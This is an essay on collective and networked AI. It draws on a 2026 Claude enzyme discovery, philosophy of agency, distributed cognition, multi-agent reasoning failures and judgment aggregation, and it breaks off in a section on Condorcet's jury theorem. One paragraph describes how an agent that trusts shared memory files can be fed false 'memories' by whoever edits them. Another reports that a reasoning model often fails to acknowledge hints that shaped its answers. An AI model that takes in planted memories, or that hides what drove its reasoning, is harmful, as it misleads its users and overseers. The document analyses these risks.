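# Collective and networked AI as infrastructure, institution or partner: frameworks for agents that are not individuals

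## What it means for an AI not to be an individual

Collective AI is artificial intelligence that works as many parts at once. The parts may be copies of one model, several different models, or a mix of programs and people. Much advanced AI now runs this way. The everyday descriptions "tool" and "person" both fit it badly, because it can decide which of several thousand leads to follow up, unlike a tool, and can work in hundreds of places at once, unlike a person. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have offered other descriptions, most of which they took from the study of firms, courts, public services and other organisations.

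### Who found the enzyme?

*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, reports the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Its scientists asked Claude, Anthropic's AI, to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours and found a family of these enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. The enzymes' genes sit beside a long row of repeated DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. At the time of the announcement, nobody knew what the new system does.

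The agents divided the work of sifting 1.94 billion clusters of related proteins, picking out some 3,500 candidates and cutting those to 20 for a closer look. According to *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, a supervising agent sent another agent to check a stretch of DNA next to an unusual group of the enzymes. That agent loaded the stretch as plain text, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, and wrote in its log that it could see an array of repeats by eye, though its instructions had not mentioned repeats. It counted the copies, measured the gaps, compared the pattern with known systems and filed a report for the scientists.

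The narrowest candidate for the discoverer of the system is the agent that read the DNA. It was one *instance*, a running copy of a model with its own task and its own context (the text it has in front of it). But it looked in the right place only because another instance had sent it there. One could instead credit the *model*, the trained set of numerical weights that all the instances shared. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), the technical report on the search, traces the recognition of the repeats to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. If this is right, any other instance in the same position would probably have recognized the repeats too.

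A follow-up test supports this up to a point. The news site Infobae reported in *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) that the company gave seven of its models the same sequences. With the DNA pasted into the prompt, the four most capable models found the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the company put the same data in files and supplied analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, and in 39% of those attempts it never read a stretch long enough to show more than one repeat. The find therefore depended on the set-up around the model as well as its weights, which is a reason to credit the whole set of agents, or the company that trained the model and built the set-up.

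People also contributed to the discovery. Abby Korn, Jason Gill and two co-authors had identified the enzyme in 2021, though they did not describe the repeats or the partner gene next to them. In a CNN report of October 2026, which Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. He had put drafts and analyses into a private Claude account. Mestre did not allege that Anthropic took the work deliberately. He raised the possibility that information about it had reached the model through training, but thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than the company's word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment. When it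 announced the find, the company said that its researchers gave the first instructions and did the laboratory work, while the agents chose which leads to pursue, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Still, four of the six people who wrote the technical report are senior molecular biologists, and their expertise presumably shaped what they asked for.

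Anthropic's own wording varies among the candidates. The announcement credits "Claude" in its headline and "Claude agents" in its summary line, and Yoon and colleagues write of "Claude Code instances", "Claude" and "Mythos 5" within a single abstract. All of these can be correct at once, because people ask who did something for different reasons. *Institutional Metaphors for Designing Large-Scale Distributed AI* (Boer and Sileno, 2018) borrows an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré: a farmer blames a famine on drought, while an international authority blames the government for failing to build up reserves. Both are real causes. Likewise, a biologist who wants to repeat the enzyme search needs to know the model and the set-up, while a prize committee needs someone to honour. Some critics would stop looking for a single discoverer. *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*,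 in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, reports their objection that AI companies present their systems as discoverers, in contrast to instruments such as microscopes, when new knowledge comes from joint work and a growing stock of tools.

### What makes something an agent

Engineers use "agent" for almost any program that carries out a task in several steps. Philosophers use it more narrowly, for a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on both together. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List gives the example of going to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. This definition doesn't require a brain, consciousness or a single body.

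The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett proposed the *intentional stance* as a way to tell whether a machine has beliefs and goals. An observer assumes that the system has certain goals and the beliefs its situation would give it, then predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those goals and beliefs would do. If such predictions succeed richly and usefully, the system counts as an agent. A child edging towards a plate of sweets easily passes this test, but a volcano fails it because physics predicts its behaviour better and attributing goals to it teaches us nothing. Boer and Sileno add that the stance is more prone to error than other ways of predicting behaviour, but that people use it anyway because it gives them a lot of predictive power for little effort.

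The instance that read the viral DNA seems to pass. If its goal was to find unusual enzymes and it took the repeats to be real, one would predict that it would count them, look for earlier descriptions and report, which is what it did. Nobody could have predicted this by working through the arithmetic of the weights by hand.

The same test applies to groups. A *collective* is any set of interacting agents, and a *group agent* is a collective that is itself an agent, with judgments and goals that can differ from its members'. Economists predict a firm's behaviour by supposing that it wants profit, and theorists of international relations treat states similarly. The pedestrians on a street fail the test, because ascribing a goal to them as a group explains nothing. Cooperation is not enough either. List holds that when workers go on strike, the individual workers are still the ones who act.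 But he argues that if social scientists cannot explain what firms do without ascribing goals to them, that is a provisional reason to believe that firms really have goals, just as physicists' need for electromagnetic fields is a reason to believe in the fields. List also suggests that group agency is a special case of artificial intelligence, which would mean that firms were artificial agents long before computer programs existed.

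Not everyone accepts successful prediction as a test of agency. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes the objection of Manuel Velasquez, a critic of corporate agency, who holds that intentions literally exist only in conscious minds and that a corporation has them only "as if", by analogy or by legal decree. Enactivists, who ground agency in the organisation of living things, require among other things that an agent draw its own boundary rather than leave that to an observer. On those grounds Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that current language models are not agents. The boundary requirement matters for the enzyme search, where Anthropic's set-up, rather than the system itself, separated one session from the next. Someone who follows Dennett need not see this as a problem, since an observer may draw the boundary wherever it gives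 good predictions, but then "one agent or 950?" may have more than one correct answer.

A *legal person* is an entity that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A newborn baby is a legal person but cannot sign a contract, so the status does not prove a capable mind. Fourie sorts agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. The corporation is a collective, non-human legal agent, and that combination is conventional. Fourie discusses the legal agency of AI systems under "individual, legal, non-human" and calls that combination controversial. But the enzyme search casts doubt on whether an AI is an individual, and a court that wanted to treat an AI as a party would first have to decide how many AIs there were.

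### What does not carry over from people

Most ideas about agents are based on human beings, who each have one body, one memory and one continuous life, and who cannot be copied or merged. These features always occur together in people, so it is easy to miss how much depends on each one.

"Claude" has no single body. Operators load the same weights onto many machines, and one machine may serve many sessions, so "Claude" has no particular location and losing any one machine would not end it.

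Memory is odder, because it is both more shared and more divided than human memory. All instances of a model share what training put into the weights, but none automatically shares what another has in its context. The instance that saw the repeats had to write them up before the scientists or any other instance could use them. The quarrel over Mestre's drafts also depends on this separation, since text that a user types into one session reaches other sessions only if someone trains on it, stores it or passes it along.

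An instance also doesn't need to have one continuous history. An operator can halt a session, save it and resume it a week later, or let it end with its task. The operator can also start two sessions from the same saved point. Both then have the same past, and neither has a better claim to be the original. Instances and models can also be merged, in a sense. One instance can read the notes of fifty others and continue from all of them, and engineers can average the weights of two closely related models to make a third. The name "Claude" covers a series of models, seven of which took part in the test on the repeats.

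Everyday practices depend more than they seem to on agents being individual humans. People who make promises, for example, will normally still be around, and remember them, when they fall due. A hundred people who independently reach the same view are better evidence than one, but a hundred copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Theories of organisations look like a better starting point for collective AI than human psychology, largely because firms have no single body or natural lifespan, and they merge, split and replace their staff. The comparison is loose, though, because a firm's employees differ from one another and have lives outside work, while the instances of one model start out nearly identical and may exist only for the job.

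### From the society of mind to electronic institutions

The idea of building intelligence as a group is older than language models. Early AI researchers tried to reproduce the mind as one program, and Boer and Sileno take the General Problem Solver, built by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon in 1959, as the archetype. Programs of this kind broke down as they grew, because pieces of knowledge interacted in unforeseen ways and the program drew obviously unintelligent conclusions. One response was to divide the mind up. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, from the 1980s, described intelligence as the work of many small agents, each mindless by itself, and attributed its power to their diversity. In 1991, Rodney Brooks argued for independent "creatures" that would each perceive and act in their own surroundings without a shared store of knowledge.

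Research on distributed AI took up multi-agent systems, in which each program perceives and acts for itself, with no view of the whole and no central controller. To make such programs work together, designers from the early 1990s borrowed terms from law, institutional economics and linguistics, such as norms, rights, duties, and speech acts like promising. They used these terms mostly to specify agents' outward behaviour exactly, in words people could follow, rather than to copy human reasoning. As late as 2018, Boer and Sileno could think of no useful system that combined interesting sets of intelligent behaviours in this way. The nearest case they found was Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, in which rival methods competed to supply the answer. The enzyme search has since provided an example, though hardly in the form Minsky imagined, because its agents were copies of one general model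 given different tasks.

### Three roles

A collective AI can play at least three roles, and a different question brings out each of them.

*Infrastructure* is a shared system that other activities depend on and that people seldom notice until it fails, so the question to ask of it is what depends on it. Mestre used Claude extensively for a dissertation, and Anthropic's biologists ran their search on it. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that many scientists may now think twice before they enter unpublished results into such tools. That is a worry about infrastructure, and it would be just as serious if Claude were not an agent.

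An *institution* is a set of roles and rules, with ways of enforcing them, that lasts even when its members change. A supermarket checkout is a small example. The law allows many valid ways to conclude a sale, the shop accommodates one of them, and the routine stays the same when the cashier changes. The enzyme search had supervisors, readers and a step where people reviewed the finds, and in principle a new instance could have replaced any of the agents. It lasted less than a day, so it was at most the beginnings of an institution. A laboratory that ran such searches every week under the same rules would come closer to being one.

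A *partner* is a party that can commit to a shared undertaking with people and see it through. Anthropic uses the language of partnership to describe a way of doing biology in which agents collaborate with humans at every step. But the instance that filed a report may be gone by the time the scientists have a question about it, and Anthropic can make promises that no instance remembers.

One system can play all three roles. A bank is infrastructure for its customers' payments, an institution with officers and procedures, and a party to contracts. A system can also play one role without another. Whole cities depend on a power grid, for example, but the grid cannot make promises. No single theory covers all three roles. Sociologists and historians of technology developed the study of infrastructure, economists and lawyers did much of the work on institutions, and philosophers who study shared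 action have given the best accounts of partnership. Dennett's test is most useful for the partner role, since only an agent can commit itself to anything. It is of very little use for working out what will stop working when a shared service goes down.

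## How thinking is spread over people, tools and records

The enzyme search was spread over many agents, their logs and reports, and the scientists who read them. This is an example of *distributed cognition*, thinking that people, tools and records carry out together. Researchers developed the idea by studying human teams, well before they could apply it to language models.

### Fixing a ship's position

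The best-known study is *Cognition in the Wild* (1995) by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who observed navigation teams on US Navy ships in the 1980s. He set out to examine how individuals think at work, and realised only after his first period of observation at sea how much it mattered that the thinking was spread over a team.

In open water one person can do the navigating. Near land, where the crew must know the ship's position every few minutes, the work may be too much for anyone alone. According to Keller and Bazerman's *Review Symposium* on the book (1996), a team of up to ten then takes over and usually repeats this cycle every three minutes:

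1. Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks between them. Each looks through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale.
2. They read off the bearings as three-digit numbers and report them over a telephone circuit.
3. A recorder on the bridge writes the numbers in the bearing log and repeats them aloud.
4. The plotter sets each bearing on a tool like a protractor and draws a line on the chart through the landmark. The ship is where the lines meet.

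This amounts to solving two equations. If the ship is x miles east and y miles north of a corner of the chart, and a landmark at (a, b) has a bearing of θ clockwise from north, then (a − x) cos θ = (b − y) sin θ. One bearing shows only that the ship is somewhere on a line, and a bearing on a second landmark determines both x and y.

Nobody on the bridge does this algebra. The gyrocompass supplies north, the alidade converts a line of sight into θ, and the chart already shows a and b, which surveyors measured years earlier. Every point on a line the plotter draws satisfies one equation, so the point where two lines cross satisfies both. The crew only has to aim, read, repeat, write and draw. In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, the philosopher Olle Blomberg quotes Hutchins's remark that each step is "a trivial task for the person who performs it".

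Two bearing lines nearly always cross somewhere, so a plotter who drew only two could easily miss a misread bearing. The plotter therefore draws three, which form a small triangle, and an error in any of them makes the triangle grow. Seifert and Hutchins report in *Learning from Error* that the teams they watched made surprisingly many mistakes but caught and corrected virtually all of them. This was partly because novices start by taking bearings and move on to more complex jobs in the same order that the data passes through the team. Whoever receives a bad number has therefore usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong. The bearing taker is in a worse position to notice an error, because they may treat a bearing as just three digits, while the plotter has to turn it back into a direction.

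The same overlap helps when a member drops out. *The technology of team navigation*, AcaWiki's summary of an earlier paper by Hutchins, lists overlapping knowledge among his influential observations. Teams often replace people, and those who stay have mostly held the junior posts, so one of them can take bearings or keep the log for a while. Presumably the overlap helps less when the plotter drops out, since a novice can't take over that job.

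*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a ship that lost an important navigational instrument while entering harbour. After a rather chaotic search, the team settled into a stable new way of working. They thought some of it out, but the division of labour arose largely because each person adjusted to the demands in front of them. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did. A more modest reading is that several people each solved a small problem and the solutions fitted together. Even so, questioning any one of them that day would not have revealed the plan.

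### Where a mind stops

Hutchins holds that such a team literally remembers and perceives. Blomberg points out that Hutchins's theory combines several claims that one could accept separately: that a team with its instruments computes, that a person's thinking can include things outside the skull, and that a team can have a form of agency. Even Hutchins's critics can accept the claim about computation, but the claim about thinking outside the skull started a long dispute in philosophy.

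In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that thinking can extend beyond the head. Under their *parity principle*, a process in the world is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking had it happened in the head. They imagine two people going to a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. The notebook explains Otto's trip in the same way that memory explains Inga's, so Clark and Chalmers argue that he also believed it before he looked. To avoid counting every phone book as part of its reader's mind, they add that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, trusts it without checking, and accepted each entry at some time in the past.

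Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being coupled to a process does not make something part of it. A mathematician's pencil is closely coupled to her reasoning, but nobody thinks the pencil is doing arithmetic. They also propose a "mark of the cognitive" with two conditions. The first is that cognition involves states with meaning in their own right, whereas ink has meaning only because people read it a certain way. The second is that cognition involves particular kinds of processing. Human memory, for example, favours the first and last items on a list, and a notebook doesn't. By this standard, they regard Hutchins's theory as an account of naturally occurring computation rather than of cognition.

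Clark replies that the notebook serves as memory in a larger system that thinks, and that coupling matters because the notebook could not serve as memory without it. The notebook need not think by itself, just as no single neuron does. On the objection about processing, he argues that a creature whose memory did not favour the ends of lists would still have a memory. His reply seems to answer the pencil objection, but it leaves open how closely Otto's use of the notebook must resemble Inga's use of her memory. The two do the same thing only when described coarsely, and neither side has a neutral way to choose how detailed the description should be.

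Software agents can be a lot like Otto. An instance that is running out of context may save notes to a file, which a fresh instance reads to continue the work. The file is always there, and the new instance may well trust it without checking. But the notes may not meet the condition that Otto accepted each entry himself, because another agent or an intruder may have written them if the folder is shared. Whatever one thinks about minds, an agent that automatically believes a file lets everyone who can edit the file change what it "remembers".

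### Knowing who knows what

People can also rely on each other to remember things, as Otto relies on his notebook. In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Wegner named this arrangement *transactive memory*. Members of a group remember different things, and each also remembers who remembers what. If one partner keeps track of the tax papers and the other of the children's vaccinations, either can find out about both by asking. Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond (1991) gave a memory task to dating couples and to pairs of strangers. The couples remembered more than the strangers when nobody was assigned topics. When the experimenters told each person which topics to remember, the couples did worse than the strangers, presumably because the instructions conflicted with a division of labour they already had.

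Copies of one model start with no such division because they all have the same training. Someone has to record which instance has read what, for example in an index that all the instances consult, because nobody learns this through long acquaintance.

An index is only useful to a member who suspects that there is something to look up. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced *hidden profiles*, decision problems in which the facts that everybody has favour a wrong option, while the facts that would decide the matter are scattered among the members. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which a group of four must choose where to take refuge. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers.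 North Hill has only a school without privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails, though there is also a driveway. North Hill looks like the worst choice. But each member also knows one more thing:

- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a massive fire is blocking the truck.

The river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and the truck and the fire rule out the tunnel, so North Hill is right. No single one of these facts is enough to settle the choice.

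Stasser pointed out that part of the trouble is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose that each person mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A fact that all four know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%, while a fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. All four private facts come up with probability 0.3⁴, which is less than 1%. Even with a probability of 0.9 per fact, the group would hear all four only about 66% of the time.

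Real groups behave much like this. *Consilience* (2026), a paper on communication between AI agents, cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, in which groups discussed far more shared than unshared information and were much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had every fact. Li and colleagues ran three such tasks, including the one about North Hill, with people and with the language model GPT-4.1. The figures are the share of correct choices:

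| | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Facts split up, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Facts split up, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| Everyone has all the facts | 60.4% | 73.3% |

In a test of 15 models on 65 tasks, groups with the facts split among their members averaged 30.1%, against 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67% in groups, 31 points below its score with full information. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But neither size nor individual skill reliably predicted how well a model did in a group, so we can't assume that more capable models will.

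The agents could reason well enough once they had the facts. When Li and colleagues made every agent put all its information in its first message, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Asking agents to share everything worked much less well, bringing accuracy to 47% on the original three tasks. Having each agent offer one or two relevant facts and a reason why the currently favoured option might be wrong raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80% on the 18 tasks. Longer discussion did not reliably help, and 20 rounds gave a lower score than 15. In the 1990s, Hutchins had similarly found that more communication was not always better in simulated communities of simple neural networks.

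How agents share information therefore matters as well as how much. A message reaches only its addressees, so the sender must know who needs it. A log can hold everything and still be useless if nobody thinks to read it. A shared table shows the facts to whoever decides, if the agents fill it in. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, split 16 clues among four small-model agents and checked their entries in such a table. A small model that answered from the table beat a model about nine times its size that didn't have the table by 58 percentage points. In the enzyme search, the agent that saw the repeats reported something its instructions had not mentioned, which the agents in Li and colleagues' experiments often failed to do.

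### Several voices in one chain of thought

The groups so far consisted of separate people or separate instances. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for something similar inside a single instance. A *reasoning model* writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Kim and colleagues argue that this chain of thought often takes the form of a conversation between different perspectives, and that the conversation partly explains why the models reason well.

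Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary chat models worked on 8,262 problems, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged their reasoning. With the problem and the length of the reasoning held constant, R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to ask a question and then answer it, 21 points more likely to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile opposing views. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46, 38 and 34 points. The judge also divided the reasoning into separate voices. It found five in one chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker, and seven in an attempt to rewrite a single sentence.

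To test whether the conversation helps, Kim and colleagues studied a small model trained to imitate R1. They found a feature in its internal activity that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", and amplified it while the model solved number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model's written reasoning became more conversational. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Amplifying a randomly chosen conversational feature also gave higher accuracy than amplifying a random non-conversational one, but only by about 4 points, so most of the gain seems to come from this particular feature rather than from conversation in general.

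In another experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and self-questioning and conflict between perspectives became more common even though neither was rewarded. Models first trained on written dialogues also learned faster than models first trained on monologues. After 40 steps, the dialogue models scored about 38% and the monologue models about 28%. With a different base model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%. The models were small and the puzzles mostly simple, but the results suggest that the conversational form is useful.

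In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) come close to saying that a model that writes like a group contains one. They describe a "community conversation" inside the model, although two of them also worked on the more careful paper by Kim and colleagues. That paper does not decide between a simulated group and one mind that simulates a group's discussion, and rightly so, because its evidence fits both. On transcripts of 1,196 real debates, the judge's estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true number. But the judge would presumably also count several speakers in a Plato dialogue, which has one author. The experiment with surprise has a similar limit. Kim and colleagues trace part of the improvement to more checking and backtracking, which one mind can do alone. A person who learned to stop and say "wait" would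 probably solve more puzzles too.

A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what happens inside it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints that influenced its answers 74.8% of the time. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of four models directly and extracted directions that correspond to eight problem-solving roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier. The role most active inside the model matched the role in the text only weakly, and on two of the models, always guessing the most common roles would have matched the text better. Random directions predicted whether an answer was correct about as well as the eight role directions did. The eight also overlapped so much that they amounted to between two and four independent directions. These results don't refute Kim and colleagues,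 who studied personality and expertise rather than these roles, but they are not what one would expect if each voice had its own mechanism.

Unlike the members of a real group, the voices in a chain of thought can all draw on the same question, the same training and everything the others have written. No voice has a private clue about the dam, so an ordinary hidden profile can't arise. Two instances with separate contexts can have one, even if each writes in a single voice. The case for treating the voices as separate agents would be stronger if an observer could predict the chain of thought better by assigning each voice its own goals and beliefs than by treating them all as one system that argues with itself. None of these experiments tested that.

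### Whose goals?

A system can think, at least in Hutchins's sense, without being an agent. The navigation team takes in information, stores it, works out positions and catches its own mistakes. But Seifert and Hutchins describe its work as support for the decisions of the conning officer, who is responsible for the ship's movement. Someone outside the team chooses the destination, and the team plots the ship's position in much the same way whether the ship is entering San Diego or leaving it.

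Hutchins would disagree. He and James Hollan have argued that goals can belong to institutions without belonging to any individual, and the team that lost its equipment did keep looking until it found another way to fix the ship's position, as something with a goal would. But every member already had the job of helping to produce a fix, so their individual aims may be enough to explain the search. Blomberg calls the claim about agency contentious, though he tentatively suggests a way to make sense of it. He also cites Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi, who observe that the theory suits highly structured systems with some overall goal, because without one it is hard to interpret what the system does as solving a problem. The analysis of who reads, records and passes on what will be the same whether that goal comes from an admiral or from a biologist who wants unusual enzymes.

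## How a group can hold judgments that its members do not

A group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject, even when every member reasons well and votes honestly. Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit based their account of group agency on this possibility.

### Three reviewers and one change to a program

Suppose that a software company has three AI reviewers check every proposed change to its code. It accepts a change if and only if the change is secure (*p*) and does what it should (*q*). One day the reviewers judge as follows:

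| | *p*: it is secure | *q*: it works | *p and q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer is consistent, but if the company follows the majority on each question, it holds that the change is secure, that it works, and that it isn't both. This happens because A and B believe the change is secure, A and C believe it works, and only A believes both.

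Kornhauser and Sager described this pattern in courts. In their example, three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two judges think there was a contract and two think there was a breach, but only one thinks both. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general problem a *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise in any group that judges connected questions. The questions can come up months apart. For example, a political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then face a vote in September on whether to cut everything else.

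AI reviewers could report probabilities instead of answering yes or no. List and Pettit leave degrees of confidence out of their account. The average of several coherent sets of probabilities is itself coherent, but the company still has to accept or reject the change. If the reviewers in the table are certain of their answers, the averages are 67% for *p*, 67% for *q* and 33% for both. A company that believes whatever is more likely than not would again believe *p* and believe *q* but deny that both are true.

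### The impossibility theorem

One might blame majority voting and look for a better rule. List and Pettit proved that no procedure for *judgment aggregation*, which turns the members' yes-or-no judgments into the group's, can meet all of these conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the procedure works for every combination of judgments that the members might bring, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
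- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- *Systematicity*: the group's answer to a question depends only on the members' answers to that same question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question.
- *Collective rationality*: the group's judgments are complete (for each proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts, among the propositions under discussion).

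The table is nearly enough to prove this. Two reviewers accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept "not both". Anonymity means that only the number of reviewers who accept each proposition matters, and systematicity means that propositions with equal support must be treated equally, so the group has to accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "*p and q*", which implies the *p* it declined to accept. For a larger odd group, adding members in pairs, one who accepts everything and one who accepts nothing, keeps the three counts equal. For an even group, List and Pettit construct a case in which "*p and q*" and its negation have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

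The proof does not depend on majority voting, so it also excludes two-thirds rules, unanimity rules and even a rule that always adopts the minority view. List and Pettit acknowledge that systematicity is the condition most open to dispute. It's far from obvious that a group should settle a conclusion the same way it settles the reasons for it.

### The ways out

Many groups do give up systematicity. Under the *premise-driven* approach, the reviewers vote only on *p* and *q*, and the company works out the rest from those votes. It then accepts the change, which two of its three reviewers would reject.

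A group can even be committed to a decision that all of its members oppose. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They should do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise wins by two votes to one, so the premise-driven approach commits the group to making it.

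The members also have to agree on which questions are the premises. A reviewer might be more confident that something is wrong with the change than about what is wrong, and so reason backwards from "*p* and *q* are not both true" to a doubt about *p*. If the company votes on the conclusion first, it rejects the change, but then it must either deny *p* or *q*, even though two reviewers accept each one, or leave its decision partly unexplained.

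Giving up anonymity means putting someone in charge. If A decides, the company approves a change that B and C reject. If B decides, the company denies *q*, which A and C accept, and if C decides, the company denies *p*. Company directors often have a limited form of this authority, and shareholders can revolt against it.

A group can also give up completeness and make no judgment on questions where support is weak. List showed that a group voting on *k* propositions never contradicts itself if it accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. With three propositions, support must exceed two-thirds, so the reviewers accept none of them. Suppose instead that there are ten reviewers, of whom seven accept *p*, seven accept *q*, and only four accept both. Both premises pass the threshold, and if the group also accepts what follows from them, it accepts "*p and q*" although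 six of the ten members reject it.

The only workable way to keep the group's views in line with the majority's on every question is to relax universal domain. If an odd number of members can be ordered from left to right so that, on every question, the yes votes are all on one side and the no votes on the other, the majority always agrees with the member in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. Discussion may produce such an order, but a group can't count on it. The remaining options, accepting contradictions or refusing to draw obvious conclusions, would leave the group with judgments too irrational to act on.

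### Why the votes on a question do not settle it

A second panel might have one reviewer who accepts both *p* and *q* and two who accept neither. Its vote on "*p and q*" would be one to two, the same as for the panel in the table. But on the premise-driven approach, the panel in the table accepts the change and the second panel rejects it. The reviewers' votes on the conclusion are therefore not enough to tell what the company will decide.

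This is what List and Pettit mean when they deny that a group's attitudes are a simple function of its members' attitudes. If the procedure stays the same, the group's judgments can still change only if some member's judgments do, a relation that philosophers call *supervenience*. But the group's judgment on one question may depend on what the members think about several others, so it need not reflect their own judgments on that question, as List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience*. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), they conclude that a group agent "has to develop a mind of its own".

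The phrase fits the political party better than the three reviewers. By September the party has a record, and to stay consistent it may have to overrule its current majority or retract something it said in January. A group that regularly checks new decisions against old ones, and sometimes corrects its members' votes as a result, does some of what we expect of an agent. AI reviewers whose instances end with each job could do the same only if someone kept the record and made the next panel read it. Even then, the panel might not be an agent, because an agent also needs goals and the theorem covers only judgments.

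### Firms, AI systems and groups of AI systems

List calls firms a kind of artificial intelligence, on the view that an agent's "hardware" can be biological, electronic or social. A firm's hardware is its people, and List uses the computer scientist Rohit Parikh's term "social software" for its procedures. Firms and AI systems both combine inputs from different sources, and to function well both must be reasonably consistent as wholes and revise their beliefs in response to new information.

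The parallel breaks down over what each depends on. A firm's judgments depend on those of its members, while an AI system's designers merely help to cause it to be the way it is, much as parents shape a child who later acts independently. List accepts that there is therefore no impossibility theorem for a single AI, but doesn't think his argument needs one. The theorem answers the suspicion that a group's views are really just its members' views, and nobody would have that suspicion about a machine whose views don't consist of anyone else's. (List goes on to ask when such agents could bear responsibility.)

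The theorem also applies to groups of AI systems, since the proof requires at least two members with rational judgments, whether or not they are people. Language models sometimes contradict themselves, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because a procedure that fails when all the members' judgments are rational also fails if it must handle irrational ones as well.

Each way out of the dilemma has different drawbacks when the members are AI systems. Among people, anonymity is partly a matter of fairness, and a judge whose vote counted for less would have a grievance. A company can give one AI reviewer the casting vote because it has the best record, without wronging the others, unless AI systems turn out to have claims of their own. The company can also easily relax universal domain, because it chooses the members. If it runs three copies that always answer alike, the dilemma never arises,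 but the three add nothing to what one reviewer would provide.

### How much a copy is worth

The classic argument for asking several voters is Condorcet's jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: there are two options, the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they neither influence each other nor share outside influences. If three such voters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With 11 voters this rises to about 92%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

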